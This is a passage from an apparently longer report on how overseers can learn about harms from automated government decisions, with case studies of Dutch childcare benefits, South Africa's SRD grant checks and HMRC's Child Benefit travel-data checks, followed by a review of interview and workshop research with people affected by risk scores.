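Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented parents from one childminding agency, compared their files and saw that the tax authority had stopped their payments as a group. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of hundreds of these families in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the authority, wrote a memo concluding that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors didn't follow her advice.

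The memo became public in 2020, when a parliamentary committee questioned officials and ministers under oath. The committee's report that December, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021 and offered affected parents at least €30,000 each. Officials initially counted about 26,000 parents, and the number later grew.

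Automation was only part of this scandal. Investigators chose some of the families by hand, and the harsh repayments came from the law and how people applied it. But the authority also used a risk score to select applications for checking, and from 2013 the score included lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Some parents suspected that their background had counted against them but couldn't prove it from their own letters. In 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator established from the authority's systems that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

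### South Africa's distress grant

South Africa's case is still open. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults with little or no income. People apply online, and the South African Social Security Agency (Sassa) checks them against government databases and then their bank accounts. Daily Maverick's *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system* (2026) draws on an interview by investigators from the group Open Secrets with Brenton van Vrede, a manager at the agency. He explained that each bank totals the money coming into an account and reports whether it exceeds R624.

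Buhle Sibya received the grant from March 2021 until January 2023, when the agency told her that the bank check had found additional income. She told the High Court that the only money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's burial. Without the grant, she said, she could no longer support herself or her daughter.

Van Vrede told the investigators that the chance of error was small, because the program simply adds up deposits. The addition is probably right, but Sibya's complaint was that the R1,000 she had received wasn't income. The bank's total doesn't distinguish income from other deposits. Busisiwe Kamolane-Kgadima and Blossom Matizirofa, whose legal centre took part in the appeal, point out in Daily Maverick that a deposit may also be a loan, a payment from a savings club or money held for a relative who has no account.

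Only the applicant could explain the deposit. She could appeal, but she had no way to give her explanation. The rules barred her from submitting evidence that she hadn't given when she first applied, and the online form had no place to upload it.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in 2023, with sworn statements from 79 applicants. Judge Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, ruled largely in their favour. He held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work or investments, which excludes a one-off gift. He found the automated bank check unfair and unreasonable, and noted that Sassa had called it a blunt instrument in its own reports.

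The sworn statements were most useful as evidence about the government databases. Applicants described being rejected because their names still appeared on a register of, say, students or people with unemployment insurance. Both sides accepted that the databases were out of date, and Twala called the applicants' evidence "uncontroverted". The case was argued on written statements, so the evidence stood because the government hadn't answered it, and no lawyer had cross-examined the 79 witnesses. Van Vrede later independently supported their account. He told Open Secrets, as Daily Maverick reported, that tax records could be 18 months old and that "a lot of people got excluded that should not have been excluded".

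The government's documents sometimes helped the applicants too. On the second day of the hearing, its lawyers produced new figures to show that fewer approved applicants were going unpaid. The judge admitted the document over the applicants' objections, but said it confirmed a serious problem because hundreds of thousands were still unpaid. The parties agreed that 10% to 15% of approved applicants went unpaid each month.

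The applicants relied on university researchers for an estimate of how many people the checks wrongly excluded, which 79 statements can't show. The researchers had estimated in 2021 that old unemployment data might lead the agency to reject 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. The judge recorded this estimate as part of the applicants' argument but made no finding on it.

The fall in approvals from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April is a poor measure of the updated digital process's effect. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes a drastic reduction in successful applicants to that process. But the regulations that took effect that April also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, so some of the people no longer approved had lost their entitlement under the new rules.

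The judge went further and concluded that the government used the checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money. Applicants can describe how the checks affected them, but not why officials chose those checks. His conclusion rested mainly on the budget, which covered 10.5 million people when the government thought more than 18.3 million might qualify. The National Treasury explained the checks differently, arguing that a large programme needs strong protection against fraud and that counting only regular income would add as much as R60 billion a year to the cost.

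The government appealed, which suspended the ruling. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, it said that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered would cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The judges asked whether online applications unfairly excluded people without phones or digital skills. They had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people receive the grant, and Sassa's contracts with six banks provide for monthly checks on recipients until July 2027.

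### Who gets heard, and when

Most people who receive a wrong decision never reach a judge. They may not know that it is wrong, or they may pay because a lawyer would cost more than the debt. Those who do sue are also a poor sample because lawyers look for clients with clear facts and good records. An error rate calculated from their cases would be far too high, but the cases are useful for showing that a particular fault exists and how it works.

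An agency can also keep the clearest cases from reaching a judge by conceding them. Madeleine Masterton challenged her Robodebt in February 2019, and the government then cancelled the debt, which left her little to dispute in court. Victoria Legal Aid had to continue with Amato's case. The cancellation helped Masterton but delayed a ruling that could help everyone else.

Delay matters more with automated decisions because the software keeps repeating its mistake while a case is being prepared. Arkansas used its algorithm for more than two years before the state judge barred it. In South Africa, almost three years passed between the 2022 regulations and the High Court's ruling, and the bank checks continue.

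Overseers can act before a final judgment and without thousands of people testifying. When a tribunal finds that one debt depends on averaging, every debt calculated the same way may have the same fault, and the agency can search its files for the others. Michigan eventually did this, and the search produced an error rate that no group of witnesses could have supplied. In Australia, Carney's reasoning stayed in unpublished decisions. The Royal Commission later recommended that the tribunal publish decisions with wider implications for social security.

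## Calls, complaints and appeals as warnings: the British child benefit checks of 2025

People can phone an agency years before a court hears their case. In autumn 2025 thousands of British parents phoned HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that also pays Child Benefit, after it stopped their payments because travel records suggested that they had left the country. Many called to say that they hadn't emigrated. HMRC changed its process within weeks of noticing the problem, but by then it had stopped payments to about 14,000 families who qualified for them.

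The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what happened. About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit, which is worth £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child. Families usually have to live in the UK to qualify, but parents don't have to reconfirm anything until a child turns 16. If a family emigrates without telling HMRC, the payments can continue for years. HMRC estimates that fraud and error in Child Benefit cost £270 million in 2024-25, or 2% of payments, and unreported moves abroad are a common cause.

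### From pilot to rollout

The check is a form of data matching. HMRC sends claimants' details to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which searches its travel records for them and returns the names of those who seem to have spent 12 weeks or more abroad. The records come mainly from details that airlines collect before a flight, so a person who books a trip and then stays at home can appear to have left. In 2025 the match covered only flights. A family that flew to France and came back by ferry appeared never to have returned, as did one that flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin and across the land border. The Home Office had advised HMRC that the data couldn't establish where anyone lived and could be used only to start an enquiry.

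HMRC ran a pilot in 2024 with a random sample of 200,000 claimants and investigated 4,183 matches. Experienced staff first checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records, which show the tax that employers deduct from wages. They dropped 527 cases because the parent still seemed to have a job in Britain. HMRC then stopped payments to the other 3,656 claimants and asked them for evidence. It eventually judged 61% of them ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit checks.

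At a workshop in May 2025, before the rollout began in August, staff moved the employment check to the end of the process. The experienced staff HMRC had planned to use weren't available in time, and it thought the check too difficult for the temporary workers who replaced them. *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* (Dunton, 2025) reports that HMRC gave MPs a different explanation, saying it had left out the check "to streamline the process".

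The workshop also approved a longer letter for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Some people who move there keep their Child Benefit under Britain's withdrawal agreement with the EU, and the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify them. The new letter had 73 questions over 14 pages, compared with 14 questions on the pilot's form. HMRC didn't test it before sending it to everyone whose flagged trip was to one of these countries, including British families who had gone on holiday.

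In the third change, the Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of one, though nobody at HMRC had decided on this. HMRC did not notice until after the rollout had started, because the proportion of claimants matched was about the same as before. Parents therefore had to account for trips they had booked two years earlier. In some cases the child had been born after the supposed emigration.

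### What parents and reporters revealed

Many of the early reports came from The Detail, an investigative news site in Belfast, working with the *Guardian*. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes families in Northern Ireland who had used Dublin Airport because its flights were cheaper. Parents in England soon came forward too. In The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*, Michael Boylan said his family had flown to France at Easter and returned by ferry. Border staff had scanned their passports at the port, but the match didn't include ferries.

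The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands without Child* describes two parents who hadn't travelled. Sharna Vincent had booked a holiday in Portugal in 2023 but was too ill to go. She told the helpline that she had worked for the same company for 30 years, which a look at her tax records should have confirmed. Jessica Paine's work trip to Mexico had been postponed. When HMRC announced it would bring back the employment check, Paine pointed out that this wouldn't help her, because she was self-employed and PAYE doesn't cover the self-employed.

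These parents knew where they had been, and several could work out which gap in the data had led to their letters. Simon Pilbrow couldn't, because he had flown from Heathrow to Vienna and back for a five-day trip, so neither the ferries nor the Irish border explained his letter. His account was still useful because it suggested that some of the flight records were themselves wrong or missing. The National Audit Office later listed incorrect and misattributed records among the causes.

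Northern Ireland, where the story began, had the highest known error rate. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs in a letter that September that the final count was 744 eligible families out of the 826 investigated there, or 90% (Marks, 2026). According to *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026), one of his colleagues had suggested that the pilot may have missed this because it probably looked at only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland. That explanation isn't very convincing, because if nine in ten of those families had been eligible, a simple table of results by region would have shown it. The pilot's error rate there may have been lower, though, since it searched only one year of travel and removed people with jobs first.

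The 744 families in the Irish border story were only about 5% of those whose payments HMRC wrongly stopped. Press reports and complaints are a poor guide to which fault affects the most people, because reporters look for clear cases and people with the same unusual problem find each other more easily.

### What the calls could show

HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first six weeks, then began opening them faster. The National Audit Office compared the number of calls HMRC handled each week with the number of active enquiries.

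| Week beginning | New enquiries | Active enquiries | Calls handled | Calls as share of active enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 312 | 871 | 85 | 10% |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 3,038 | 132 | 4% |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 8,668 | 1,131 | 13% |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 21,769 | 2,798 | 13% |
| 3 November | 0 | 15,015 | 2,803 | 19% |

HMRC had expected more calls as it opened more enquiries, and says it realised in about mid-October that it needed to act. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month. About 60% of the enquiries began after the week of 29 September, when the share of calls had already tripled.

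The warning is easier to see in hindsight. At the time, 13% may not have looked very different from the 10% in August. A call does not show whether the caller is eligible unless someone asks and records the answer. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls between August and February, nearly as many as there were enquiries, but some parents may have called more than once, so this does not mean that nearly every family called. The increase in November also came partly from HMRC's decision to let parents confirm their eligibility by phone.

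### How many families were eligible

HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries in the first rollout and stopped payments in each case. The published counts of eligible families range from 3,600 to 17,048, mostly because they measure different things at different times. The March 2026 figure comes from another letter by Marks, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

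| Published | Families | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Over 3,600 | Payments restored so far | Dunton |
| January 2026 | 17,048 | Payments restored by the end of December, including by mistake some cases that HMRC had never opened | Dunton |
| March 2026 | 13,700 | Families confirmed as eligible, after HMRC corrected its data | Beyond the Vote |
| June 2026 | "Over 8000" | Apparently the 8,829 confirmed as eligible without the employment check | National Audit Office |
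| June 2026 | 14,156 | Those 8,829 plus 5,327 cleared by the employment check | National Audit Office |
| September 2026 | 14,400 | Everyone confirmed as eligible by 27 July | Marks |

The smaller June figure, which appeared in the auditor's press release, is misleading by itself because HMRC had also stopped payments to the 5,327 families whom the employment check later cleared. In January, Treasury minister Tomlinson had told Parliament that HMRC couldn't completely separate the cases cleared by that check from those where parents supplied evidence (*Child Benefit*, 2026).

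The number judged ineligible varies for similar reasons. In April the auditors counted 9,010, or 38%, while HMRC's own table showed about 9,500, because the auditors had left out 507 families who were asking HMRC to reconsider. By July the number had fallen from about 9,500 to 9,300, or 39%.

The auditors calculate that 54% of the matches investigated in the pilot were ineligible, compared with 38% in the rollout. Both figures include the cases removed by the employment check, so moving that check can't explain the gap. HMRC attributes the gap to letting parents confirm their eligibility by phone, which made eligibility easier to prove and may have let some ineligible families through.

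There could also be mistakes in the other direction, because HMRC ends payments to people who don't reply. It had judged only about 1,000 families ineligible by the end of December, but 9,600 by the end of February, after deadlines had passed. HMRC said in January that 5,600 families hadn't answered letters or calls and that it deemed them to have left the country. Many probably had, since families abroad may never see letters sent to their old address. But some may have moved across town or given up on the form. The published figures don't separate families that HMRC knows left from families it never heard from.

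### HMRC's response

HMRC made its main changes within two to four weeks of the problems emerging. It trained the temporary staff to do a simpler employment check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also set up a dedicated phone team, apologised, gave families four more weeks to reply and offered compensation to anyone who could show financial loss or distress. Stopping new enquiries mattered too, because HMRC had roughly 14,700 matches it hadn't yet acted on, and if they resembled the others, over half of those families were eligible.

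When the second rollout began in March 2026, HMRC no longer stopped payments at the start. Families now get at least a month to reply, then another month after suspension before HMRC decides. Staff check employment first, and the travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC excludes people from Northern Ireland who left through the Republic, and cases where the child was born after the trip. It asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four, and parents can upload it.

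According to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, advice groups had suggested a simpler improvement, which was for the letter to ask whether the claimant had actually made the trip. The new form lets people declare that they didn't travel as planned.

By late July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries in the second rollout and closed about 650, finding nearly half of those families ineligible. The employment check alone would be expected to produce a similar share, since leaving out the 5,327 families it cleared would raise the ineligible share in the first rollout from 38% to 49%. The new figure may well change as more cases close. Marks expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million originally forecast, and is considering a longer search period again, this time with safeguards.

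HMRC has a reasonable case for continuing. It estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, or about £6,300 for each ineligible claim. That's nearly three years of payments for a family with two children, so the estimate must include more than the first year's stopped payments. HMRC also argues that targeted checks burden families less than regularly asking millions of them to prove their eligibility. The chair of the Public Accounts Committee called the scheme promising but thought HMRC had managed the first rollout badly (Civil Service World, *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*).

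HMRC also argues that complaints stayed low and that by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. This is weak evidence. HMRC counted complaints about all its Child Benefit checks together, with no separate count for this one. Compensation depended largely on complaining, so the small number of payments adds little to the small number of complaints. The auditors found that HMRC mostly measured compliance and collected little information about claimants' experiences. HMRC couldn't tell them how long families had waited on average for payments to resume, or how many had received the 14-page letter.

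### Why complaint counts mislead

The number of complaints depends on how many people an agency has wronged and on how likely they are to complain. Suppose an agency wrongly stops payments to 1,000 people in each of two groups. If 20% of those in one group complain and 2% of those in the other, it receives 200 complaints from the first group and 20 from the second. The agency might conclude that its system treats the first group ten times worse, and focus its effort there. Even if it had wrongly stopped payments to 5,000 people in the second group, it would receive only 100 complaints from them.

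Differences this large can build up from smaller ones. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980), the legal scholars William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat described three steps that come before a dispute: recognising that something has harmed you, holding somebody responsible, and asking for a remedy. If 80% of a group take the first step, half of those take the second and half of those take the third, 20% complain (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). In another group, with rates of 40%, 25% and 20%, only 2% do.

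A parent whose Child Benefit stops will usually notice the missing money. She might still assume that HMRC knows the rules better than she does, or be unable to answer 73 questions in her second language. HMRC knew before the rollout that women, ethnic minorities and people from abroad were over-represented among claimants. It couldn't have learned from complaint totals whether people in any of these groups were losing payments without complaining.

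Comparisons over time have the same weakness. An agency that improves its phone line will probably receive more complaints, and one that hides its phone number will receive fewer. Treating a rise as bad news therefore gives managers a reason to make complaining harder.

### Calling a random sample

An agency can avoid much of this problem by contacting people instead of waiting for them. Suppose HMRC had picked 400 of the families it had flagged at random, called them, and found that 60% were eligible. The usual 95% margin of error is

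1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 400) = 0.048

or about five percentage points. HMRC could then have been fairly confident that between 55% and 65% of all the flagged families were eligible, which for 23,794 enquiries means roughly 13,100 to 15,400. It could have done this in mid-September, when it had opened about 2,000 enquiries and hadn't yet sped up. Calling 400 families is a small job beside the 22,500 calls it later handled.

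The agency has to choose the families at random and find out about nearly all of them. If it reached only 300 of the 400 and found 240 eligible, it might report a rate of 80%. The true figure could be anywhere from 60%, if everyone it missed had emigrated, to 85%, if all of them still lived in Britain. This bias can be large. Of the cases HMRC had closed by the end of December, 92% were eligible, but by July the figure had fallen to 61%, because people who still lived in Britain tended to answer first. Staff would need to look for the missing families in tax, school or health records, and also check some of what people told them by phone, since a claimant who had emigrated could say that she hadn't.

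A sample of 400 is also too small to show much about small groups. Northern Ireland had about 3.5% of the enquiries, so the sample would include around 14 families from there. To find out whether the match worked worse in Northern Ireland, HMRC would need a separate, larger sample of those families.

HMRC did make follow-up calls during the second rollout to offer help and find out how well people understood the process. If it chose some of those people at random and published the results, it would have the measure of claimants' experience that the auditors couldn't find.

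### What appeals can add

A family that HMRC judges ineligible can ask for a "mandatory reconsideration", in which HMRC looks at the decision again, and can then appeal. These challenges are better evidence than the number of complaints, because someone examines and decides each case. One successful appeal can also reveal a fault that affects thousands of other cases, as the early Robodebt rulings could have done.

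Like people who sue, though, people who challenge decisions are not representative of everyone affected. In *The Appeal of Internal Review* (2003), David Cowan and Simon Halliday studied people whom two English councils had refused help with homelessness. Some hadn't asked for a review because they didn't know they could, some because they expected the council to back its own decision, and others because they were worn out.

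An overturn rate can be a share of appeals or a share of all decisions, and the two can differ widely. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 refusals, of which 200 are wrong. Sixty of the people wrongly refused appeal, along with 20 of those correctly refused, and the tribunal decides every case correctly. It overturns 60 of 80 appealed refusals, or 75%, but only 6% of all refusals. The true error rate, 20%, lies between the two. If tribunals rarely overturn correct decisions, the share of all decisions overturned gives a minimum for the error rate. The share of appeals overturned is usually higher than the error rate, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal.

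The Detail reports that about 14% of all the pilot's decisions that a family was ineligible were later overturned, which suggests that at least one in seven was wrong. This fits with HMRC's original statement that the pilot had removed about 2,600 people and the auditors' count of 2,245 ineligible, which is 14% lower. If the figures describe the same cases, about 350 people, a quarter of the 1,411 finally confirmed as eligible, had first been told that they weren't, and got their money back only because they challenged the decision.

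In the first rollout, the number of families judged ineligible fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July, a drop of about 3%, with some reconsiderations still to come. HMRC may have made better decisions this time, since it had already cleared many families by phone, or fewer of the wrongly refused families may have challenged the decision. Either would produce a low overturn rate, and HMRC could find out which is right by tracing a random sample of the families who never replied.

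## Interviews and workshops with affected people

People who never phone, complain or appeal may still talk to a researcher who seeks them out. Interviews can also address questions that no complaint form covers, such as whether the system should exist. But most affected people have never seen the software that ranks them, so a researcher has to explain it before asking what they think, and the explanation can influence their answers.

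### Finding people who will talk

One American county, evidently Allegheny in Pennsylvania, uses a risk score to decide which homeless people to house first. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, discussed the score with 12 people who were or had been homeless, four county workers and five people from charities. Each session lasted nearly two hours and paid $60, an amount county staff had suggested. The researchers found the 12 through outreach workers and charities that homeless people already knew. Recruiting this way reaches people who would ignore a stranger's email, but it misses those who avoid services altogether. A street medicine worker in the study raised much the same concern about the county, saying it should worry about "who's not in the waiting room".

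Many American child protection agencies use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate for abuse or neglect. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) discussed these scores with 35 people in seven online workshops. Fourteen were parents who had been through the system, and most of the others worked in child protection or related professions. The researchers offered participants $50 for a 90-minute workshop and two short surveys. They recruited about a third of the participants through an organisation for affected parents, and its leaders helped run the two parents-only workshops.

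That organisation also trained parent advocates, and ten of the 14 parents worked in advocacy or parent training. They had probably seen many cases besides their own, which gives them a good claim to expertise by Collins and Evans's standard but also makes them unusual. A mother whose only contact with the agency was a short investigation that ended well would have had little reason to join.

Payment makes up for only some of the burdens of taking part. A mother who has to say whether an agency took her child may relive the removal, so the researchers asked participants only whether an agency had ever investigated them and let them decide what else to mention. Some participants wanted to know who would gain from the study. One wondered whether the people who invented the scores were running it to prepare answers to their critics, and a mother asked the lead researcher whether he was doing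 it for his career. Her question was fair, because the researchers would get a publication even if no agency changed anything.

### Explaining a system nobody has seen

Kuo and colleagues explained the housing score with eight comic strips, one for each stage of its design, from the choice of purpose to the handling of feedback. Each strip began with a few drawings to set the scene, followed by a blank panel with an open question. In one strip, the question was, in effect, how a computer might predict who would come to harm on the street. After each participant answered, the researcher showed them some anonymous answers from other people. In most strips, a last panel then showed what the county had chosen, so participants could compare it with their own ideas.

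This order let her give her own answer before the official one could narrow her thinking. Meeting people one at a time also let a homeless person disagree with a county worker without having to face him. Many at the county doubted that people without technical training could say anything useful about the score. The county had held sessions about it before the launch, but staff and charities remembered no follow-up.

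Participants can also try the software themselves. For *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024) built a crime map of Milwaukee from six years of police records of robberies, thefts and stolen cars. In 2019 they gave it to 39 residents, 14 technical experts and seven law enforcement officers. The map spreads each crime over the surrounding area, adds up the results and shows the highest totals as hotspots. A setting called the bandwidth controls how far the map spreads each crime.

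Suppose two equal clusters of thefts are 800 metres apart. With the map's default method, they merge into one hotspot once the bandwidth reaches half that distance. The map shows two hotspots at a bandwidth of 300 metres, but at 500 metres it shows one, centred halfway between the clusters, where no thefts occurred.

The residents and technical experts tended to change the settings and produce different maps, and residents learned that the hotspots were estimates that depended on the settings. The officers often accepted the first map they saw. Haque and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stick with whatever one sees first. Seven officers are too few to be sure, and they may have left the settings alone because they cared more about district boundaries and links between crimes than about the exact hotspots.

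Researchers have tried similar exercises with gig workers. Zhang and colleagues (2022) used workers' ideas about how the apps' algorithms behave, known as "algorithmic imaginaries", to help the workers design alternatives. *Navigating Multi-Stakeholder Incentives and Preferences* (2023) describes other examples, including two rounds of design workshops with British cycle couriers. Couriers can say what they want an app to consider when setting their pay even if they don't know how it does so now.

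Mapping exercises cover the people and procedures around the software. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied Avola, which applies legal rules to help caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. They printed a large map based mainly on Avola's entry in the city's public register of algorithms. Six people from the city, the ombudsman's office and two civil society groups then marked what was missing, first alone and then together. One of the ombudsman's staff said that a claimant's contact with a caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. None of the six took part as a benefit claimant.

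The civil society groups still helped by asking what Avola's incident reports contained and what anyone did about them. The researchers had already obtained the city's assessment of the system's effect on people's rights, which the register mentions but doesn't include. In it, city staff wrote that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Without counting errors, however, the city couldn't know that they were rare. The researchers found no evidence that Avola had wrongly refused anyone, but they used the assessment and the participants' questions to show how a mistake could go uncorrected if a caseworker trusted the software and the city dealt with each complaint separately.

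### Objections to what the system predicts

The housing score estimates how likely a person is to experience three things in the next year if she stays homeless: more than four visits to an emergency room, a mental health hospital stay paid for by Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), and a jail booking. The county treats these as signs of harm. A formerly homeless participant thought these measures favoured people who caused problems for others over those who suffered privately. A charity worker thought they measured costs to powerful institutions. County workers pointed out that some people go to the emergency room to get out of the cold. The street medicine worker was more concerned about people who weren't going into hospital and who slept beside busy junctions so the noise would drown out the voices in their heads.

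These objections would still stand if every prediction were correct. A young woman who has just become homeless might be in great danger but not go on to visit a hospital. She would rank near the bottom, and a developer who compared the score's predictions with later hospital records would find no mistake. The American healthcare algorithm that used past spending to measure illness had the same problem.

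In the child welfare workshops, participants thought the data described the agency more than the family. The head of a private agency, who had grown up in foster care, said that six past cases meant six occasions when the agency hadn't helped. The same six cases might raise the parents' risk score. Participants suggested using the data to evaluate agencies and caseworkers instead. Teachers and some others are required to report suspected abuse, and two participants wanted software that would advise them when not to.

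### What the records leave out

The housing score relies on county records, which contain little about people who avoid public services. One man told Kuo and colleagues that he had gone to hospital in severe pain and staff who had seen his history searched him three times for drugs. He left, so his record would show less hospital use, which could lower his score. A county worker gave the example of someone who visits the emergency room every week and then stops because he has moved into a tent, where his health is probably getting worse. Participants also said that free clinics don't keep medical records and that people hiding from a violent partner may give false details.

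Some of the evidence supported the county's case for the score. The county had introduced it partly to replace a questionnaire that asked people whether they had, for example, exchanged sex for money. It worried that such questions were distressing and the answers unreliable. It still uses a version of the questionnaire in some cases, and one participant admitted getting housing by being "a really good test taker". Questionnaires therefore favour people who know what to say, although relying on records instead leaves out people who stay away from services.

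Participants disagreed about whether scores should take race into account. One charity worker asked how a score could be fair if it ignored race, given the discrimination that Black people face. An African American participant who was homeless at the time thought race wasn't important, because anything can happen to anyone. Several participants in the child welfare workshops wanted scores to leave out demographic data, though some research suggests that including it can reduce disparities. An overseer can't settle such questions by asking for a single community view.

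### Fear of speaking up

In child protection, asking for help can lead to an investigation. One mother told Stapleton and colleagues that after she called a domestic violence hotline, the agency investigated her and removed her child. Another said that communities hide their struggles instead of seeking support. Some participants were therefore wary even of using the scores to offer families help.

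The researchers in these studies mainly treated retaliation against people who criticise a system as a risk to guard against. Stapleton and colleagues kept participants anonymous, partly because caseworkers might face retaliation. County workers told Kuo and colleagues that the county discouraged them from overriding the housing score. A homeless person invited to an interview by a county outreach worker might also hesitate to criticise the county, although the researchers explained that they were independent. Neither study measured how often people face retaliation, and those who fear it most are unlikely to volunteer for an interview.

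### What visa applicants work out together

Some affected people compare cases without a researcher asking them to. Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications by complexity and to approve the eligibility of some automatically, while officers make all refusals. For *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected 3,227 Reddit posts about Canadian immigration. They used software to group the posts by subject, then read the three groups that dealt specifically with visitor visas, about 5% of the total. They compared these posts with the government's published impact assessment.

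In the assessment, the department said its algorithm wasn't difficult to explain. Applicants had no explanation of their own results, so they tried to infer the rules from each other's cases. One said Canada had refused a friend a transit visa because of his finances, although he had reported C$1,500 for a four-hour layover. Others asked how much money to show in the bank, or whether a US visa would speed up the process.

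The applicants' theories may be wrong, and a refusal is weak evidence about the software because an officer made the decision. The posts are better evidence of how delay and uncertainty affect people. One pregnant woman, whose parents had already been unable to get visas, asked whether to apply again before the birth or wait until the next year. The department rated the system as having "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms, and Das and colleagues argue that official ratings overlook this kind of harm. The posts can't show whether the software made waits longer or shorter, because nobody knows how long the same people would have waited without it.

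No interviewer prompted these posts, so a researcher's questions couldn't shape them. But people probably post more often when something has gone wrong, and the researchers couldn't retrieve posts that users or moderators had deleted.

### How researchers shape the results

To reduce hours of conversation to a few findings, researchers attach short labels, called codes, to passages and group similar codes into themes. Kuo and colleagues recorded about 38 hours, produced 1,023 codes and ended with three main themes. At least two researchers coded each transcript and discussed their disagreements. They didn't calculate how often they had agreed, because their method treats interpretation as something researchers develop together. They checked their reading of the quotations with participants, but another team might have drawn different themes from the same interviews.

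The choice of questions probably matters more. For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, Brown and colleagues (2019) also held workshops about child welfare scores with community members and staff. According to Stapleton and colleagues, Brown's team worked with an agency and asked about specific design choices. Brown's team found that people who distrusted the existing system were uncomfortable with its algorithms, and the team recommended more transparency and better communication.

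Stapleton and colleagues worked independently and asked whether agencies should use the scores at all. Their participants proposed training caseworkers better and giving money directly to families, and some wanted to abolish the child welfare system. Alexandra Chouldechova co-wrote both papers, so the contrast isn't simply between rival groups. An agency that asks only how to improve a score is unlikely to learn that people would rather not have one. An independent team can ask whether people want a score, but Stapleton and colleagues concede that agencies have no reason to follow such a team's suggestions.

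Explaining a system can also change people's opinions of it. Of the 32 people who answered the survey question in the child welfare study, 19 disagreed that the scores would lead to better outcomes. The paper's appendix also gives 19 as the number who moved from being neutral to disagreeing between the surveys before and after the workshop. If both figures are right, nobody had disagreed beforehand.

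Stapleton and colleagues conclude that the workshops hardly changed participants' views, and most participants agreed. But more than half of the participants seem to have changed their answer to this question within a single session. Learning how the scores worked may have given them good reasons to change it. They had also spent an hour discussing the scores with other people, many of them critics, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

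Some objections may not apply to the system an overseer has to judge. Haque and colleagues had built their own map, and Stapleton and colleagues described a typical score to people from different parts of the country. Many of their participants objected to the use of postcodes, for example, but that objection matters only where an agency's score uses them.

### Why interviews can't show how common a problem is

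One true account is enough to disprove a general rule. If the county assumed that people who need medical help get it, the man who left the hospital would be a counterexample. His account doesn't show how many others did the same.

Twelve interviews would be too few to show reliably how common a problem is, even if the researchers had chosen people at random. If three of the 12 described the same problem, the true share of people affected by it could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. Recruitment through charities and outreach workers adds a bias that this range doesn't include.

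A small study can also miss a problem completely. If a problem affects a share p of people, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen participants has experienced it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of people affected | Chance that 12 participants include one | Chance that 60 participants include one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 45% |
| 5% | 46% | 95% |
| 20% | 93% | Over 99% |

Twelve interviews will probably uncover a problem that affects one person in five, as long as participants recognise it and feel able to mention it. They are much less likely to uncover a problem that affects one person in a hundred, so if nobody mentions one, that is very weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Such a problem would affect 100 people in a system that scores 10,000.

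The county could find out how often people in danger get low housing scores. Street doctors could assess a random sample of the people they meet, without seeing their scores, and researchers could then count how many of those in most danger had scored low. The interviews suggest where to look for these people. A sample drawn from hospital records would miss anyone who avoids hospitals.

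## Surveys and experiments on being watched at work and in exams

Unlike a dozen interviews, a survey of a thousand people can show how common a problem is, if the people who answer resemble those who don't. Researchers have surveyed warehouse workers, delivery riders and students about the software that monitors them. Others have run experiments testing whether people react differently to being monitored by software than by a person.

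### Amazon's warehouses

More than 700,000 people work in Amazon's American warehouses. Most of them scan items as they work, and the company uses the scans to measure each person's speed and idle time. *Pain Points* (Gutelius and Pinto, 2023) reports a survey of 1,484 of these workers, conducted in the spring and summer of that year.

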